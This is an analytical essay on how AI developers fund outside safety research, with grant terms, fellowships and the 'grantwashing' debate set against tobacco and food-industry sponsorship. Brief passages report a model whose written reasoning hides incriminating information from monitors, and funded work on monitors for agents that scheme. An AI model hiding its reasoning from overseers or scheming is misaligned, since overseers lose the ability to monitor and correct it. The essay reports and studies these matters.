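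Another, more innocent explanation for results that favour sponsors is that companies pay for large trials of products they have good reason to expect will work. This makes some figures hard to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. But successful drugs attract citations, so a sample of highly cited trials will contain many successes whoever pays.

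In nutrition, the effect on answers looks weaker. Akl and Khamis report that food-industry studies were 1.31 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions, but the interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, which just includes no difference. The choice of questions looks more skewed. In a sample of research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% dealt with physical inactivity as a health risk and 10% with highly processed food. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues) examined randomised trials of dietary treatments for obesity. According to the summary in *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023), industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to manipulate specific nutrients and less likely to test changes in eating habits. Someone who compared only the answers of sponsored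 and unsponsored nutrition studies might conclude there was little to worry about.

Alice Fabbri also led a review of all the research her team could find, in any field, on industry funding and research agendas. They found 36 articles. In 19 of them, the University of Sydney (2018) reported, industry tended to favour topics related to things companies can sell. Seven others drew on internal company documents, and ten asked researchers about their experience. The review is reasonable evidence that company-funded research has a different mix of topics, as one would expect. It is weaker evidence that the field as a whole neglects anything, because public funders may cover what companies leave out.

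Some studies of universities more broadly have found that commercial ties did not significantly skew research agendas. In *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) cite studies on both sides and object that all of them rely on case studies or on asking the people involved, who may not notice what influences them. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the surveys in which researchers do report an influence.

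Testoni and colleagues analysed 95,415 articles published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 most influential health and biomedical journals. Molecular biology accounted for 40% of the most frequent terms, and the microbes and carriers behind recent epidemics for about 1%. Large drug companies such as Roche and Merck were among the 200 institutions that appeared most often. Testoni and colleagues conclude that these companies help to set the research agenda. The data are consistent with that, but molecular biology could also dominate the journals because public funders want it or because it has been so productive. The tobacco council's grants for basic biology present the same difficulty in separating a funder's influence from other causes.

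### Telling selection from influence

There is much less research on fossil fuel funding. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a review that went through thousands of articles on industry funding of research and found only a handful about oil and gas. One of the few quantitative studies is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, by Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*, they used software to analyse more than a million sentences in reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The study reports that centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy,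 while centres that depended less on such money favoured renewable energy.

Bordoff and Heal (2025) dispute this in *Comments on Almond et al*. They argue, among other things, that the software cannot measure how favourable a text is towards gas or renewables. If they are right, the pattern itself is in doubt. Their criticism appeared on the website of Columbia University's energy policy centre, which has an obvious interest in the matter, but one can check whether a program classifies sentences correctly without knowing who raised the question. In a separate *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, they add that Almond et al. acknowledge having no causal evidence about funding.

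This second point would hold even if the software worked perfectly. Gas companies may have given money to centres that already favoured gas, or the centres may have come to favour gas after the money arrived, perhaps without noticing. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, would produce the same pattern. To separate them, we would need to know what the centres wrote before they were funded, the kind of comparison Holman and Bruner made for Morganroth. A funder could also separate them by awarding grants to qualified applicants at random, but a company that wants favourable research has little reason to do so.

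The difference affects which safeguards are worth having. The Columbia centre, on whose website Bordoff and Heal published their papers, says that contributions for its benefit are general gifts, which it can allocate as it sees fit. That protects well against a donor who wants to dictate conclusions, but not against one who gives without conditions to whichever centre already agrees with it. Holman and Bruner make a similar criticism of published guidance on industry funding, which recommends freedom to publish, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by a third party. They think these rules are sensible, but the heart-drug researchers could have followed all of them and the companies would still have chosen whom to fund.

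## What do AI developers fund outside their own laboratories, and on what terms?

To apply Holman and Bruner's criticism to AI, we need to know who picks the topics and grantees in each programme and who controls the papers. Developers publish some of these terms, but their announcements often leave out important ones.

AI developers support outside research in four ways. They give cash grants, mostly to universities and nonprofits. In place of cash, they give compute credits, which are free or discounted use of a company's models or computers. They also let researchers study their AI systems, with access ranging from ordinary use to inspecting a system's internals, training or usage records. In paid fellowships, researchers receive a stipend for a few months and work with a mentor from the company. One programme often combines several of these.

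### Cash grants

In October 2023, four of the largest AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has more than $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association. The Forum gives only a combined total for all donors, so the companies' share is unclear.

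The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. For the first round in 2024, it approached researchers directly, without an open competition, and supported work on better evaluations of the abilities and risks of the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, grantees could study only models already in use, and the results would be public.

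In late 2024, the fund called for second-round proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published about a year later, reported that eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million between them. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Any of these projects could produce findings that embarrass the donors, which was seldom true of the tobacco council's ordinary grants.

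In June 2025, after the call for proposals but before the awards, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Until then, the fund had something like a firewall, a set of rules that keeps a funder from choosing topics, selecting grantees or controlling publication. Now the companies' own association manages grants for research on their models, though nothing in the Forum's account suggests that they wanted to remove the firewall. The Forum says the proposals were rigorously reviewed but doesn't name the reviewers, and neither of its grant announcements gives terms for intellectual property or for withdrawing money. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that target urgent bottlenecks.

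OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started a programme of similar size, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in December 2023. The company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are much more capable than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI suggested topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and promised applicants an answer within four weeks. The announcement did not cover publication or ownership of the results.

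OpenAI was more explicit about its terms in a smaller commitment in November 2026, which followed its earlier grants for mental health research. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, it pledges $2 million to an international research network, mainly for tools to measure the risks and opportunities of AI for young people. The participating teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

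Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a joint call for research proposals in June 2026, worth up to $10 million. Its partners are Google.org, which is Google's charitable arm; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. The subject is what happens when large numbers of agents from different organisations deal with one another. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities:

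- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents behave and fail
- the protocols that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control whole populations of agents

Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exploratory projects can receive up to $300,000 and more ambitious ones up to $1 million, over one or two years. Schmidt Sciences manages the process, but all the funders consider the applications, and whichever funder pays for a project may add its own conditions. Awardees normally keep their intellectual property. One selection criterion is that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway, which should stop the funders from paying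 for research that companies would have done for their own benefit. However, the funders wrote much of the agenda, since the call drew on three recent documents, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

The call also rules out lobbying and any research "whose outcomes are focused on advocating for specific policy or legislation". The ban on lobbying is ordinary, since American law limits how much lobbying charities may do. The ban on advocacy research goes further, and would presumably exclude a study written to argue for compulsory testing of AI agents, but not a study of agents that a regulator might later cite in support of such testing.

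Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones. Those depend on progress, among other things, as did renewals of the tobacco council's one-year grants. This is reasonable, since few funders want to keep paying for a stalled project, but a funder that can decline to renew has little need for a formal right to withdraw.

### A public fund with company donors

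Developers also contribute to a government programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project supports research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, contributed computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Other support came from public bodies and philanthropies.

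In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that more companies had joined the coalition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new funding total at £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and the institute gives no separate figure for Microsoft.

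More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's own researchers helped 101 shortlisted teams improve their proposals but could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. The 60 successful projects received an average of about £450,000 each. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. In another, a group at Stanford is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

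OpenAI joined after much of this work was complete. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the fund could support. The timing makes this plausible, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. The award announcement does not make clear whether any company did so.

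Some of the outside experts who guide the programme's research focus have ties to developers. The UK AI Security Institute lists Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who is on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is among the 60 grantees. The institute does not say that the advisers choose grantees, and it tells applicants that it considers conflicts of interest throughout the assessment. The field is small, and a programme that excluded everyone with a connection would lose many of the people best able to advise it.

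The Alignment Project discloses more of its conditions in advance than most company programmes do, although some are strict. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that recipients own their intellectual property but must give the project a free worldwide licence to use it. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, against agreed milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. The publication terms are surprisingly vague for a programme that exists to support independent research. Restrictions vary with the project and the source of its money, so the institute advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results.

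The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Credits and model access

The smallest awards are credits. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its public models, to be used within a year, and reviews applications every three months. Its areas of interest include alignment, fairness, misuse and effects on society, but it also welcomes proposals on other subjects. Recipients must follow a separate policy on sharing and publication.

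Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also usually gives researchers $1,000 worth of access, for topics in AI safety and alignment that it considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and may reject any of them without giving a reason. Rejected applicants can still carry out their projects by paying the normal price for access.

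The companies' usage policies are a bigger obstacle for some kinds of work. Safety researchers often do red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which can look like misuse to an automated monitor. Anthropic's programme gives no exemption, and the company acts against accounts that break its rules too often. Researchers already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and those who look for ways around a model's safeguards can apply to a separate scheme that rewards such discoveries. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policies, and those who think they were suspended in error can appeal through its help centre. Both companies have reason to be careful, since a criminal could pose as a researcher, but Anthropic's approach lets outside researchers with a contact at the company do work that others cannot.

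Thinking Machines Lab, a younger developer, made a larger offer on 24 August 2026. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promises up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The grants are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two of its own, and many of its suggested topics concern the dangers of releasing such models. The topics include whether a developer can build in safeguards that survive later training by somebody trying to remove them, and how much harm a released model could enable beyond what was already possible. The company says that even negative or impossibility results about such safeguards would help, and it invites proposals on other topics.

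Credits cost a company less than their face value if it can supply the service for less than it charges. They are worth their face value only to somebody who would have bought the service anyway. A researcher with $50,000 in cash could instead hire an assistant or study a competitor's model.

Few of these programmes give researchers more access to models than the public has. The AI Safety Fund's first grants were only for research on deployed models. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their credits to public models, and Anthropic gives unreleased models only to a very small number of partners, who test them before release. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do research that requires the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. An outside researcher with credits can record how a model behaves, but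 usually cannot examine how the company trained it or what an unreleased version does.

### Fellowships

Anthropic's fellowships are worth far more than its credit awards. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on safety research with Anthropic mentors. Anthropic said at the time that similar collaborations had already sped up progress on its own safety priorities. By January 2026 it was recruiting several groups a year and offering fellows $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. A four-month fellowship therefore comes to roughly $125,000, equal to 125 of the company's standard credit awards.

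Fellows mostly use public models and other outside tools, and their projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities. The aim is a public output such as a paper, and over 80% of earlier fellows produced one. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start date for the next group and lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Judging by their names, at least two of these tracks need not involve safety, so not every fellowship should be counted as safety funding.

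OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and covers subjects including safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. OpenAI (2026) promises mentors, a monthly stipend and computing support, but gives the amounts only on the application form. Fellows must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits but no access to the company's internal systems.

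OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. Farrow reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, including the superalignment team, and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out the coincidence, but the timing proves little, because a fellowship with mentors and office space takes more than a few hours to arrange. OpenAI probably knew the article was coming, though, since reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish.

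A company's staff can also mentor researchers through another organisation's programme. MATS, an educational nonprofit, ran a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from organisations that don't sell AI models, such as the nonprofit Redwood Research. It paid fellows $5,000 a month and up to $8,000 a month for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. Some companies fund researchers without mentoring them. Mace AI, a Miami security firm that tests AI agents for weaknesses, is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia in 2026–27. The UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes this as a gift with an option to renew, and does not give the amount.

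### How much money is this?

The most useful comparison for this outside funding would be developers' spending on safety research in their own laboratories. OpenAI wrote in its Alignment Project announcement that it invests heavily in such research but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it spends a tenth or a thousandth as much on independent work.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave a single organisation, Redwood Research, about as much as governments, companies and charities together gave to 60 projects through the Alignment Project. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project's £27 million is also worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The AI Safety Fund, backed by four of the world's largest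 AI developers, announced a total less than a third that size.

Public programmes can be smaller still. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks. The grants total at most £4 million, less than OpenAI alone gave to the Alignment Project.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants and expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year. Model safety is one of four areas the $130 million covers, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Zaremba did not say how much each would get. A quarter of the $130 million would be nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project, but much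 of the money may go to laboratories, hospitals or schools that do no research on AI models.

Philanthropic money can also depend on how well the AI industry does. Stan reports that the next wave of it depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If those shares do badly, developers might have to cut their funding at the same time as some of the philanthropists who could have replaced it.

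### Who controls what

The table covers the main programmes. Where it mentions that an announcement has no rule, the contract with the researcher may still contain one.

| Programme | Topics | Selection | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund's priority areas | Meridian at first; the Forum has managed the fund since 2025 | First-round results public; no rule in the second announcement |
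| OpenAI Superalignment grants (2023) | OpenAI's suggested directions, others allowed | OpenAI | No rule in the announcement |
| Multi-agent safety call | The funders' joint agenda | The funders | No general rule in the call; each funder may add conditions |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with outside advisers | Assessment panel and board; funders may also score | Case by case, depending on the funder |
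| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI's priority areas | OpenAI | Paper, benchmark or dataset expected; no approval rule in the announcement |
| Anthropic Fellows | Projects must fit Anthropic's priorities | Anthropic | A public output is the aim |
| Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab | Researchers propose; each company names its interests | The company | OpenAI has a sharing and publication policy |

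## Where does AI funding most resemble doubt production?

Much of the safety research that developers fund concerns what future AI systems might do. Research on harm to people who already use chatbots is more awkward for the companies, because families are suing them over that harm.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, and OpenAI denies responsibility. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a court combined about a dozen cases against the company for pretrial proceedings in February 2026, and the Raines still had no trial date in October.

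In a case like this, the family generally has to show that the product helped cause the death, while the company does not have to show that it was safe. Inconclusive research therefore favours the company, whose lawyers can argue that the family's experts are claiming more than the research shows. Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok made a similar argument when they asked a Los Angeles judge to exclude expert testimony on how their platforms affect young users, saying that the experts were unreliable. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, decided that jurors could hear the testimony (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, 2025).

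### The grantwashing argument

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Less than three weeks later, J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps accused the company of grantwashing in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025). Critics use the word for small, publicised research grants that improve a company's image without enabling conclusive research. Matias and Epps are academics who study AI and developmental psychology, and they want more research on AI and mental health.

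The argument starts with the size of OpenAI's grants, which ran from $5,000 to $100,000. The largest was less than a sixth of the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918. OpenAI's whole programme would have paid for about three projects of that size. Good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients, a series of studies and support for participants at risk, all of which cost money.

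OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which Matias and Epps think would help most. The company has reportedly developed ways to identify users who may be in distress, and outside scientists could study such records under rules that protect privacy. Matias and Epps argue that without records or enough money, the studies will inevitably be inconclusive. Other researchers will then have to clear up the misconceptions, while policymakers will ask less of OpenAI because it seems to be regulating itself.

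The last step in the argument is that company funding can harm the scientists who accept it. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to anyone who takes its money. Their refusal is understandable, since OpenAI's lawyers had recently asked for a list of the people invited to Adam Raine's memorial. A scientist who accepts even $5,000 may lose access to the people who know most about the worst cases, and may face questions about integrity when testifying in court. A jury might give extra weight to a company-funded scientist who reported harm anyway, but the scientist has no similar way to overcome a family's refusal. This part of the argument is the most convincing because it holds even if the funded study is excellent. Its weakness is that Matias and Epps do not say how many families refused.

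OpenAI's critics accept that science cannot yet establish whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths, which makes the comparison with tobacco less exact. After 1964, the cigarette companies were disputing something scientists had settled, whereas the critics accuse OpenAI of helping to keep a real gap in knowledge open. They take no position on whether it does this intentionally. Prolonging real uncertainty could do as much damage as disputing settled science, but it is harder to recognise, since an honest scientist would also call the question unsettled.

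### What the grants could and could not show

Matias and Epps's figures match those in OpenAI's call for applications (OpenAI, 2025). Their claim that the studies must be inconclusive is weaker, because it depends on what the studies are for. OpenAI suggested research on how people express distress in different languages, whether its safeguards recognise slang, and how a chatbot should talk to teenagers or the bereaved. It wanted papers, datasets, classifications of model behaviour and sample conversations. A team with $50,000 could collect the slang that teenagers in one country use for self-harm and test whether ChatGPT recognises it. This would require no usage records and could produce quite a definite answer.

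Small grants can also pay for part of a larger project. A UK government fund paid for the simulations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), and Microsoft AI paid for its study of human ratings. The paper discloses that one author works for Microsoft and owns its stock. The method could help outsiders check many chatbots, including Microsoft's.

None of OpenAI's suggested topics was directly about whether chatbots make people ill, or how often. Applicants could propose other subjects, but the largest grant, $100,000, would have been small for a study of this one. Suppose that 2% of teenagers develop a serious mental health problem in a given year and that heavy chatbot use raises the figure to 3%. A study would need about 3,800 light users and 3,800 heavy users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical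 significance. A $100,000 grant would provide about $13 per participant. A study with 200 teenagers in each group would find, on average, four cases among the light users and six among the heavy users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the larger study would not settle whether chatbot use causes distress, because teenagers who are already unhappy may turn to chatbots more. Usage records could help by showing whether signs of distress came before or after heavy use. Researchers could not diagnose teenagers from their conversations alone, but they could combine the usage records with surveys or medical records if participants agreed.

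Matias and Epps are therefore right that the programme could not have answered the question at issue in the lawsuits, although much of it was never meant to. In this respect OpenAI resembles the sugar industry, which paid for ways to make its product less harmful but showed less interest in measuring the harm. Other company projects have a similar emphasis. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) describes an Anthropic call for benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, including tests of whether a model answers a distressed user safely. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. These tests are useful, but they assess what the model writes, not what happens to the person reading it. A project at the Child Mind Institute comes closer to measuring that, using OpenAI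 Foundation money to develop ways of tracking young people's mental health both while they use chatbots and over time.

The results of the 2025 grants are difficult to judge. In a January 2026 update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the successful applicants. The money would have covered only 20 projects at $100,000 each. The update does not name the winners or say how many there were, so its readers cannot follow the projects or notice if one is never published.

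### Meta's Instagram grants

Matias and Epps say that Meta, then called Facebook, did the same thing in 2019 when it funded six teams to study safety and well-being on Instagram. The original terms largely support this account. Facebook (2019) offered up to $50,000 for projects lasting up to a year and encouraged the winners to publish. It also told them that Instagram "will not provide any data to research teams" and prohibited them from collecting data from the platform automatically. The company had also refused data to the winners named in *Announcing the winners of the Instagram Research Awards for Social Technologies* (2018). Facebook's *2021 Instagram request for proposals on safety and community health* (2021) repeated the $50,000 limit and the refusal to provide data.

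The 2021 call drew more than 200 proposals, and leaders of the company's own research organisation chose the winners. Meta's *Announcing the recipients of Instagram research awards on safety and community health* (2021) describes the six winning projects. One team would study cyberbullying, another coordinated harassment, and a third how to warn people who take selfies at dangerous beauty spots about the risk of drowning. The announcement also lists six projects, including one on how "likes" affect adolescent girls' body image, whose leaders are not among the recipients named on the call's page. Six winners are too few to show a pattern, but the drowning study is an example of research that could save lives and would reveal little about whether Instagram harms teenagers' mental health.

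Matias and Epps write that while Meta was advertising its commitment to science, its leaders were pressing its internal researchers to change their work. They cite an October 2025 ruling by the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The order is damaging to Meta, but it is less relevant to the 2019 grants than they suggest, because it concerns four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, more than three years after the call for proposals, and the pressure described in them came from Meta's lawyers.

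In two of the documents, Meta researchers relayed legal advice to remove parts of their research that showed what the company knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators might use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta claimed attorney-client privilege over the documents. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the claim because the privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that these communications had done so, and did not decide whether they had.

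Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*) and told Engadget that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (*Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Courts have since ruled both for and against Meta. A federal judge in California refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field (2026), *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July 2026 the District's appeals court let Williams's decision stand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's appeal, says the court did so because it found no "clear and indisputable error", so the court did not necessarily agree with her.

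None of the four documents concerns the outside grants, but they suggest why a company might prefer outside research to its own. Meta's staff had the data and could produce findings that would hurt the company in court, while its grantees received $50,000 but no data. Pepples had warned of the same legal risk at Brown & Williamson, where he said in-house research could become a "smoking pistol".

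Outsiders can produce damaging evidence without a company's help. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that two juries found Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. The witnesses in the New Mexico case included a co-founder of the NYU centre and a former Meta executive, and their study of Instagram came up at the trial. AI researchers can do similar work. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that researchers tested eight popular chatbots and found that protections against suicide and self-harm did not extend to most other conditions. But outsiders can show that a safeguard fails more easily than they can show how many people became ill as a result.

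### What has changed since the criticism

OpenAI's next large programme was more generous. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million in September, with up to $1 million for each project, well above the median that Matias and Epps used for comparison. The company welcomed studies of how patterns of use relate to teenagers' development. It also promised to judge applicants partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies. This answers part of the criticism, though another criterion was how well the project complements OpenAI's internal research.

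The table compares the terms that the two companies published.

| Programme | Largest grant | Usage data | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram, 2019 and 2021 | $50,000 | Refused | Encouraged |
| OpenAI, mental health, 2025 | $100,000 | None offered | No rule in the call |
| OpenAI, teen development, 2026 | $1 million | None offered | Encouraged but not required |

SmarterArticles points out that researchers have about four months between learning of their award in November and reporting progress early in 2027, and may spend much of that time getting ethical approval. This deadline suits surveys and interviews better than longer studies, though it does not rule those out, since OpenAI asks for early findings only where appropriate. OpenAI also did not require researchers to register their methods and main outcome in advance, a step that would make it harder to change the question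 after seeing the results.

AI companies have also funded an organisation that tests their products. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in spring 2026. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, and its backers include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Taking money from companies whose products it rates gives the nonprofit an obvious conflict of interest. Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist who had joined the institute, wrote that the funders "get no say over what we publish" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Common Sense Media also has a policy barring funders' employees from the institute's advisory board.

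These assurances come from the institute itself, but readers can check them against Common Sense Media's product ratings. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that it has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Future ratings of the same companies' products will be better evidence, since a nonprofit that was critical before it received the money may become less critical afterwards.

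### Telling underfunding from doubt production

We can learn more from how a company uses the results of a study than from the size of its grant, which may be small only because the company is stingy. Small studies often miss real effects, so it would be misleading for OpenAI to announce, based on a 200-person pilot, that independent researchers had found no link between ChatGPT and self-harm. The tobacco council did something similar when it issued a press release playing down Friedman's study of heart disease.

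It would be worse if the company's lawyers or lobbyists used such a pilot to argue that its products were safe. Matias and Epps cite no example of OpenAI doing this with research it funded, and there could be none from the new programme, which had not yet awarded its grants. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026), a €500,000 programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gives some reason to keep watching. OpenAI required "Legal & Comms sign-off" before making an award and planned to use the outputs in its dealings with policymakers and regulators. The sign-off let the departments that handle lawsuits and publicity turn down a project, as the tobacco companies' lawyers could. However, it applied to awards and not to findings, and companies normally have lawyers check contracts.

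OpenAI's public position on regulation is evidence against the comparison with tobacco. When it pledged money for research on child safety in November 2026, OpenAI also restated its support for laws requiring regular risk assessments and safeguards for young users. A company relying on doubt would more likely argue that such laws were premature. OpenAI may still oppose particular bills, and it has an interest in shaping the ones it supports.

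The evidence on data access is less favourable to the companies. Instagram refused to provide data, and OpenAI did not offer it in either of its main funding calls on harm to users. Caution is reasonable, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. It would be a stronger sign of doubt production if a company refused a request that had proper privacy protections while citing its own analysis of the same records in its defence. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to hand over statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, so the regulator may be able to check claims based on such analysis even if outside scientists cannot.

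The teen development grants will be a good test of this resemblance. Every project must send OpenAI a final report, but none has to publish one. OpenAI will therefore know about any unfavourable results even if the public does not, and can choose which other results to publicise.

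## What safety capacity has developer money built?

Developer funding is least convincing in research on harm to chatbot users. The money looks better spent on research into what the most capable models can do and how training shapes them, where outsiders have studied developers' own systems and published some embarrassing results.

### The case for the money

AI developers are often more candid about the dangers of their products than the cigarette companies were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, classes Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the report, Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating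 information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. A company trying to cast doubt on whether the risk exists would be unlikely to publish these findings.

AI developers are selective about which dangers they admit. A company that warns that its model is a formidable hacker also advertises the model's abilities. Admitting that a chatbot had contributed to a customer's death would cost the company money and bring no such benefit, and OpenAI denies responsibility where this has been alleged. Still, a researcher who finds that a model is dangerous does not contradict the sponsor's public position, whereas a tobacco grantee who found that smoking caused cancer would have.

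People who do the funded work argue, more practically, that outsiders need what developers have. Ben Mueller and Seth Donoughe lead SecureBio's AI team, which tests models for biological risks. In *SecureBio AI* (2026), they call it a milestone that the team had worked with developers to make models safer, in addition to studying models after release. SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to filter several models' training data.

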